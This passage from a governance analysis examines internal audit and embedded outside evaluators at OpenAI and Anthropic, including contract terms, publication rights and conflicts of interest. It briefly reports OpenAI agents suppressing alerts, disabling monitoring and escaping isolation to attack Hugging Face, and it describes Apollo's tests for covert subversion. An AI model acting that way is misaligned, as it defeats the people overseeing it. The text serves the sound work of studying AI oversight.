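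News reports of the lawsuit do not list breach of the October 2025 agreement among its claims. It is unclear whether the complaint relies on the agreement in another way, for instance as one of the safety promises it calls misleading. Disputes under the agreement go to the same San Francisco court, so Bonta could have sued under it there. But he might have had to prove that the directors considered something other than the mission, which would require evidence from inside the boardroom. According to the Economic Security Project, a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI had already asked him to evaluate whether OpenAI was honouring the agreement.

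The complaint draws partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, including, according to the Associated Press, its October announcement that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The state has good reason to use such evidence, but other developers may conclude that it is safer to write less down. California could follow the EPA's example and take candour into account in a settlement, if OpenAI's disclosures prove complete.

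### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

No comparable agreement with a state appears to protect the internal reviewers at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so their authority comes mainly from company policy. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, made the final decision on whether a model was safe enough to deploy. They had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The trust can elect some of the directors, which gives it influence over the board, and the board can remove the chief executive.

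Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 made corporate councils, such as its AGI Safety Council, responsible for approving the response to a dangerous capability. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company, led that council at the time. The framework did not say who appoints a council's members or who can overrule them, so outsiders could not tell how independent the councils were.

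At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, senior insiders have made the first judgment about safety. The main difference is who oversees those insiders. OpenAI's foundation committee can halt a release, while Anthropic's trust acts mostly by choosing directors. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, a much larger company whose board oversees many other businesses.

### The proposal for internal audit

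Safety teams and committees assess models, but no one necessarily checks how well they do it. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), Gomez, Buick and colleagues propose that internal auditors do this. Internal auditors examine whether an organisation's controls work, and they report to its board instead of the managers who run the controls. Banks, listed companies and public bodies commonly have internal auditors. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking AI developers' organisational controls or their compliance with their own safety frameworks.

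An internal auditor would not decide whether a model like Astra was safe. The work would be divided roughly as follows:

1. Engineers and safety staff test the model, isolate it and respond to alerts.
2. Reviewers such as the Safety Advisory Group judge whether the results justify a release.
3. Internal auditors check whether the first two groups did what the company says they do, and report any failures to the board.

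An auditor at OpenAI in June 2026 might have drawn a random sample of alerts from the cyber tests and asked whether the person who handled each one knew what earlier alerts had revealed. This could have shown, before the agents attacked anyone, that staff were not passing information on. It would also have produced an error rate, provided the sample included alerts that staff had dismissed as minor.

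Auditors must not run the controls they check, or they would be judging their own work. In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety teams with research and named an interim head of Safety Systems, according to Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va en plena fuga* (2026). The merger may help safety staff understand new models sooner, but it strengthens the case for auditors outside the combined group.

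Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits at three levels:

| Level | What auditors check | Cost and friction | How quickly the results go out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Tests for dangerous capabilities, refusals and filters | High | Quickly |
| System | Access controls, logging, monitoring and response to incidents | Medium | Moderately |
| Governance | Who can approve, escalate or block a decision | Low | Slowly |

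Outside evaluators already do some work on models, so internal auditors may add most at the other two levels. The Hugging Face attack supports this, since the problem was that the isolation failed and warnings did not reach the right people, not that OpenAI had underestimated its agents' hacking skills. An audit of governance alone would be cheap, but it could easily become a check that meetings took place. *Caremark* already gives directors a reason to hold meetings, so auditors would also need to test whether the reports given at them were true.

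Internal auditors have better access than most outsiders, and they remain at the company after a review ends. With unrestricted access, they could have studied the events in May that OpenAI excluded from the six-day review, and checked a few months later whether the repairs had worked.

A company can also combine employees with outsiders. Gomez and colleagues favour having an internal chief auditor bring in outside specialists and give them different levels of access to sensitive material. This lets a developer use scarce expertise without revealing its most valuable secrets to everyone involved.

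### Auditors who depend on their employer

Professional rules for internal auditors are designed to protect them from the managers they examine. Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' Global Internal Audit Standards, the board approves the internal audit function's budget and the appointment or removal of its head. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group lacks these protections, which are meant to stop a chief executive who dislikes a report from dismissing its author or leaving too little money for the next one.

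An auditor with a protected budget can still have a financial stake in an audit's findings. If an auditor owns $2 million of the company's shares, and an adverse report would delay a launch and reduce the share price by 5%, writing the report would cost the auditor $100,000. A developer could avoid this by paying auditors only in cash, though it might then struggle to recruit people whom other teams would pay in shares.

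It is harder to protect auditors' judgment from their career interests. An auditor who hopes to join a research team later has a reason not to annoy its leaders, and there are few other frontier developers to work for. Like the members of Boeing's unit, auditors might also fear for their pay or their jobs. A developer could reduce the problem by giving its chief auditor a long fixed term and generous severance pay. It could also bar auditors from moving straight into teams they have examined, but that might deter the technical experts it most needs.

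An internal auditor is not necessarily worse than an outside auditor who wants more work from the same company. In New York, fleet garages were stricter than commercial ones, though they had much less at stake than an AI developer does.

The protection internal auditors get from reporting to a board also depends on which board it is. The EU's Code of Practice requires a developer to assign responsibility for assurance about its risk management to the board or an equivalent body, but lets the developer decide who does the work. At OpenAI, internal auditors could report to the company's audit committee or to the foundation's safety committee. The safety committee seems better, because its chair has no seat on the company's board and its members appear to need staff. The auditors would probably still be company employees on loan, so the foundation would have to control their pay and dismissal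 as well as receive their reports.

Having internal auditors report directly to the board would also make bad news harder for directors to ignore. If auditors told the directors that AI agents kept escaping, and the directors knowingly did nothing, shareholders would have much stronger evidence of bad faith under *Caremark*. The company would remain liable for its auditors' mistakes, as it is for those of other employees. The public would gain less, because internal audit reports are normally confidential. An attorney general might obtain them, but probably only after something had gone wrong.

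Internal auditors also need checking, and professional standards call for an outside assessment of the internal audit function at least once every five years. That interval may be adequate for a bank, but Gomez and colleagues cite a rate of one major AI model release roughly every 110 days, which would mean about 16 releases between assessments. Even with annual assessments, there would be about three releases between them. A frontier developer would therefore need outside assessments much more often than every five years, and would have to publish the results if it wanted outsiders to trust its auditors.

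## Outside evaluators chosen by AI developers

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in an essay that AI developers give outside evaluators continuing access to their internal work. Anthropic committed to this, and on 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that his company would do the same. Such embedded evaluators could examine routine decisions that researchers on a six-day visit never see. But each developer would choose its own evaluators and negotiate terms with them, so the evaluators' independence would depend heavily on the contract.

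### From pledges to contracts

Amodei wanted evaluators to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets*. Altman committed OpenAI to "employee-like access", as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes.

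Evaluators had previously worked on much worse terms. METR (2026) disclosed that it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a standard confidentiality agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its summary. Reuters saw a contract that can stop an evaluator from publishing a developer's confidential information without consent. Almost everything an embedded evaluator learns may be confidential, so such a clause could let the developer block publication of the evaluator's findings.

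The developers did not give up this control immediately. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control. One of the people said that Anthropic's position had shifted by 8 October in its talks with some evaluators.

Anthropic and OpenAI both disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said it had told familiar evaluators that they controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

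Anthropic's distinction between new and experienced evaluators is understandable, since a newcomer is more likely to misread an unfamiliar system. But it means a new evaluator has to earn its independence from the company it evaluates, and a harsh first report might make that harder.

### METR's team inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced its arrangements on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers:

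1. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
2. Those in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which they can challenge in public.
3. Those in the third tier have access similar to an employee's, with publication rights like those in the second.

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal access as the company's risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with these staff as they would with colleagues who work on AI risk, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The company can't veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents or practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly question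 them without revealing the redacted material.

News reports differ on whether METR may see Anthropic's customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture (the models' internal design). An early report, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, lists these as subjects that Anthropic can redact, which implies that METR may see them. Reuters later described them as off limits.

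The difference between not seeing information and not being allowed to publish it matters most for architecture, because a model's design affects how much it can work out before writing anything down. METR's main remaining disagreement with Anthropic in 2025 was about what a model could do without visible reasoning. If METR can see the architecture, it can give readers a judgment based on its own inspection, even if it can't publish the details. Otherwise, both METR and its readers must rely on Anthropic's description.

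Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, is still working out its arrangement with Anthropic, which is also talking to Hugging Face.

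The need for approval in the first tier is a serious limit because a developer that can block one report can commission another. In the earlier example, where 20% of models were unsafe, a pass from the strict assessor left a 2.6% chance that the model was unsafe. Now suppose the developer hires three such evaluators, whose mistakes are independent, and publishes a pass if it gets at least one. The chance that an unsafe model gets a pass rises from 10% to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The chance that a model with a published pass is unsafe then rises to about 6.3%, even though every evaluator was strict.

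Nothing suggests that Anthropic has hidden a review in this way. It could reassure readers by publishing a list of every review it commissions, including any whose results it withholds.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares the METR arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that large banks get whole teams of examiners and a process refined over decades. He thinks six people will spend most of their time just keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents.

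Krell is right that METR's team can't read everything, but it may not have to. If the team drew 100 internal safety decisions at random from a complete list and found no serious errors, it could be about 95% confident that the rate of serious errors was below 3%. The sample could still miss a rare but disastrous mistake, but it would be much better evidence than a few documents that Anthropic had picked.

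A more basic difference is that bank examiners work for the government. A bank can't choose its examiners or opt out of being examined. Anthropic invited METR and, as far as the public knows, has no legal duty to keep working with it.

### Four agreements at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, the day California sued it. It had signed agreements with four evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and *checkpoints* (copies of a model saved during training). Each evaluator's access depends on what its assessment needs, and the four agreements differ widely.

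Apollo has the most detailed terms. It is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developer. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will test:

- OpenAI's training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not provoke it.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI was using them internally.
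- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

The third claim is especially useful because it concerns what OpenAI's models have done, not only what they do in tests. But Apollo can examine only the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). If a model attempted subversion outside the agreed period, Apollo could correctly report that it had found nothing.

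OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI also selects the employees whom Apollo may interview, so an employee who doubts a safeguard may never meet the evaluators. Apollo must send follow-up questions about confidential information through OpenAI.

Apollo will publish two reports describing its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential evidence, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it ("attestation" in the agreement) or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

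Attestation has a legitimate purpose, since an employee may be mistaken or know only some of the facts. But it also lets the company decide which of its employees' statements reach the public. Apollo's right to disclose a refusal makes this power less useful to OpenAI, because readers can take the refusal as a warning sign, though they still won't know what the employee said or how serious it was.

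METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers misaligned behaviour in the company's largest *reinforcement learning* run to date. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. Within that run, METR can choose what to look for and design its own experiments. It will see checkpoints, records of what the model did in training and tests, and the results of OpenAI's monitoring. A second assessment would cover the monitoring itself, but it depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope.

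Transluce has six weeks to examine whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough and broad enough. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to thezvi. This gap is significant because an internal model caused some of the worst damage in July. Transluce and OpenAI also plan another assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027 to examine how test results affect decisions to release a model.

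Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor training and fix unwanted behaviour. The results are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. thezvi thinks this resembles contract work, which seems fair. Such work could make models safer while giving outsiders little evidence about whether OpenAI's safety claims are true.

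| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | By Anthropic | By OpenAI | By OpenAI | By OpenAI | By OpenAI |
| Payment | None, but free model use | Not reported | None, but free model use | Not reported | Not reported |
| Access | Similar to risk staff | Agreed models, periods and questions; selected staff | Checkpoints and records from one training run | Approved models, documents and researchers | "Deep", but not defined |
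| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models subvert control undetected | Misaligned behaviour in that run | Quality and coverage of alignment tests | Monitoring and improving training |
| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions | Two reports; redactions; attestation for interviews | Reports expected; detailed terms not reported | Nothing on internal-only models | Some findings |
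| Termination | No end date reported | After four months | No end date reported | After six weeks; eight more intended | No end date reported |

Reports of these agreements do not mention whether a developer can end one early. This could matter as much as the rules on publication, because a developer that can stop an investigation at any time can prevent a report without vetoing it. The agreements would protect evaluators better if they guaranteed a minimum period for the work and let evaluators publish what they had found when a developer ended it sooner.

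### How the agreements compare with METR's proposal

METR published its proposed terms for outside evaluations on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. According to Reuters, it proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. For independent experiments on unreleased models, METR wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have. This would include training code and the company's simulation tools, according to Mother Jones.

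Anthropic's agreement with METR comes fairly close. METR has access similar to an employee's, can publish without approval, and can complain openly about redactions. It is less clear whether METR can speak to staff in private. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR, but an employee who wants to criticise a manager may need a guarantee of confidentiality.

OpenAI's agreements are further from METR's proposal. The company acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. Apollo can interview only staff selected by OpenAI. But Apollo is free to explain redactions and refused attestations, which is close to the openness METR asked for.

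Critics say the agreements also fall short of Altman's pledge. thezvi points out that they are short pilots, and that the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and have limited access to staff. None of the four assessments mainly checks whether OpenAI is following its own safety policies, though the one Transluce plans for 2027 comes closest. An evaluator checking compliance might have examined OpenAI's disputed decision about safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex.

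Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI can also approve each member of an evaluator's team, and argues that a truly independent investigation would not give the company so much control. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, which is a reason for caution about its tone. Readers can still check most of its criticisms against the terms.

The critics see some value in the programme. thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode calls METR's task extremely narrow but considers the collaborations a reasonable first step.

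OpenAI does not appear to have directly answered the claim about Altman's pledge. Its announcement did not mention the pledge. It presented the agreements as a first phase, with further embedded assessments to follow, and as supporting OpenAI's commitments under the White House Accord, which does not require employee-level access. The present terms don't give evaluators that access. If the next phase does, OpenAI will have kept its promise late; otherwise, it will have replaced the promise with a weaker one.

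### Three dismissed researchers

OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the stated reason was some form of inappropriate information-sharing during an outside safety collaboration. He does not say whether the dismissals were justified, and the public evidence is not enough to tell.

One of the three, Mikita Balesni, says that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and scope. He says he asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. According to thezvi, all three regard the November agreements as a retreat from that pledge and think the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants.

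These three knew from experience what outsiders had needed in order to understand the July attack. They may have a grievance against their former employer because they lost their jobs, but their criticism of the agreements doesn't depend on who was right about the dismissals.

Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, they could affect the new assessments, because employees who know that colleagues lost their jobs over contact with outsiders may volunteer less information to Apollo or METR. The company could reassure staff by publishing exactly what they may tell an embedded evaluator and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those rules.

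### Money, shares, free access and jobs

An evaluator can depend on a developer in several ways, and a rule against one of them may leave the others untouched.

METR has gone furthest to avoid financial dependence. It accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to METR's *Featured Research*. METR says on its website that it has not taken funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers. It relies on other donors, and METR's *Updates* records commitments of about $71 million over six months in 2026, enough that it doesn't need any particular developer's fee.

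Apollo Research takes a different view in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), arguing that evaluators should receive fair pay, as they do in larger and better-established industries. Payment from developers creates the conflict of interest that affected auditors in Gujarat, but donations may not fund enough evaluators for every developer. A central fund, like the one in the Gujarat experiment, could pay the evaluators instead.

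Owning shares in a developer is a separate problem from being paid by one, because an evaluator who receives no fee could still lose money if a bad report reduces the developer's value. METR's ban on donations from developers' employees does not cover everyone with a financial interest in a developer. One of its donors is Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy of Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, whose fortune came largely from Google shares. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has criticised METR's links to people and investors connected with Anthropic, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic contra los peligros*. A donor's shares are a much weaker influence on an evaluator than the evaluator's own, particularly when the evaluator has many donors.

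Goodfire has a more direct tie to OpenAI. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable without the sale. Turning down that much money suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but its owners still have a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI because OpenAI might try to buy the company again.

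Free model access is harder to give up. METR uses free tokens, the units in which developers measure and sell model use, for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. A developer that withdrew them could therefore disrupt all of this work. METR could use its donations to buy access to public models, but it cannot buy access to an unreleased model if the developer refuses. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

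Evaluators and developers also hire from the same small group of people. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and other METR staff came from Anthropic. Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI before starting the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

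Former insiders often make better evaluators because they know which records a developer keeps and which questions its staff will find awkward. *Oracle* suggests that they may also find it harder to criticise old friends. The hope of a future job with the developer is probably a greater danger, because evaluators could lose that chance by criticising it. A waiting period before evaluators could join a developer they had examined would reduce that danger, though it might deter recruits, as a similar rule might for internal auditors.

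METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports. Its rules on payment and donations probably help readers more than the disclosures do.

### The developers' case for limits

Developers have good reasons not to give every evaluator unlimited access. A competitor that learned how a rival trained its best model could save months of expensive experiments. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that the companies feared embedded evaluators could take such secrets to rivals. Both companies are seeking very high valuations, and investors would pay less for a company whose methods had leaked.

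Outside evaluators can also lose secrets by accident. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its public-facing systems. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive in either incident. Its precautions include six levels of confidentiality, with the most sensitive information restricted even within the organisation (METR, 2026). But a developer that shares information with several evaluators still has to trust the security of each one.

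Evaluators make mistakes too. Mother Jones quotes Greenblatt as saying that the AI agents that helped review the Hugging Face attack often produced work that was wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A developer with the right to comment on a draft can point out such errors before publication. It doesn't need the right to approve the draft, because an evaluator that rejects a correction can print the developer's reply.

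The shortage of evaluators also makes it harder to stop developers from choosing their own. Random assignment worked in Gujarat because many firms could do the audits. If only a few organisations can competently test a frontier model for subversion, a lottery might assign a biological weapons specialist to examine a monitoring system. But limited access is partly responsible for the shortage, since new organisations can't learn this work without seeing a developer's systems.

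These arguments justify some of the limits better than others. Concern about trade secrets justifies keeping training methods out of a public report. It doesn't obviously justify letting OpenAI choose whom Apollo interviews, since employees can discuss a safety decision without explaining how to build the model. It also doesn't justify having a developer's staff watch embedded evaluators at work, a precaution that Reuters says was under discussion. Observers might prevent leaks, but they would also discourage the private conversations that METR wants.

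Anthropic's terms for METR are the best evidence that a developer can give an outside evaluator more freedom. Anthropic competes directly with OpenAI and has similar secrets, but it lets METR's team use internal systems and publish without approval. However, Anthropic has given these terms only to METR, which had already reviewed its work several times. OpenAI had also worked with METR before November, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain METR's narrow scope there.

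### Proposed standards

Neither the pledges nor the White House Accord defined independent evaluation in much detail. The EU's Code of Practice requires outside evaluators to have appropriate access but gives little practical guidance on what counts as appropriate. Several groups have tried to set clearer standards.

The audit framework by Brundage and colleagues defines four *AI Assurance Levels* (AAL-1 to AAL-4) according to how much confidence an audit can justify. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems. The highest involves continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. MINT Research notes that under the framework, a credible audit requires deep access.

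These levels could stop a developer from describing very different arrangements with the same word. Transluce's six weeks and METR's continuing presence at Anthropic are both "embedded" evaluations, but Transluce's is much nearer the bottom of the scale. METR's is higher because its staff can follow events as they happen and return to a subject later. METR's evaluation is probably still well short of AAL-4, since METR relies on systems that Anthropic runs and has no power to demand what the company withholds.

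AEF-1 is a standard that sets rules on independence, access and transparency for outside evaluations. METR contributed to it, according to METR's *Careers*. These are worth judging separately, because an agreement can be strong on one and weak on another. For instance, Apollo's agreement is fairly transparent because Apollo is free to explain what it couldn't examine, but Apollo's access depends heavily on OpenAI's choices.

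More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter in September calling for broad access, protection from retaliation and independent control of findings. OpenAI published similar principles that month. They call for developers and evaluators to agree on scope and access before testing and to disclose methods and conflicts of interest. Evaluators would control their findings, while developers would protect sensitive information. The main disagreement is over who decides what counts as sensitive. The letter's principle of independent control would give evaluators a strong claim to decide, or at least to take a dispute to a neutral party. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo lets OpenAI keep evidence out of the public report, and Apollo can only explain what difference the omission makes.

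All of these standards leave the choice of evaluator to the developer. They are also voluntary, so an evaluator offered poor terms can refuse the work or publish the terms alongside its findings. A refusal puts little pressure on a developer that can hire someone less demanding, but it would put much more on a developer that had to find a willing evaluator before releasing a model.
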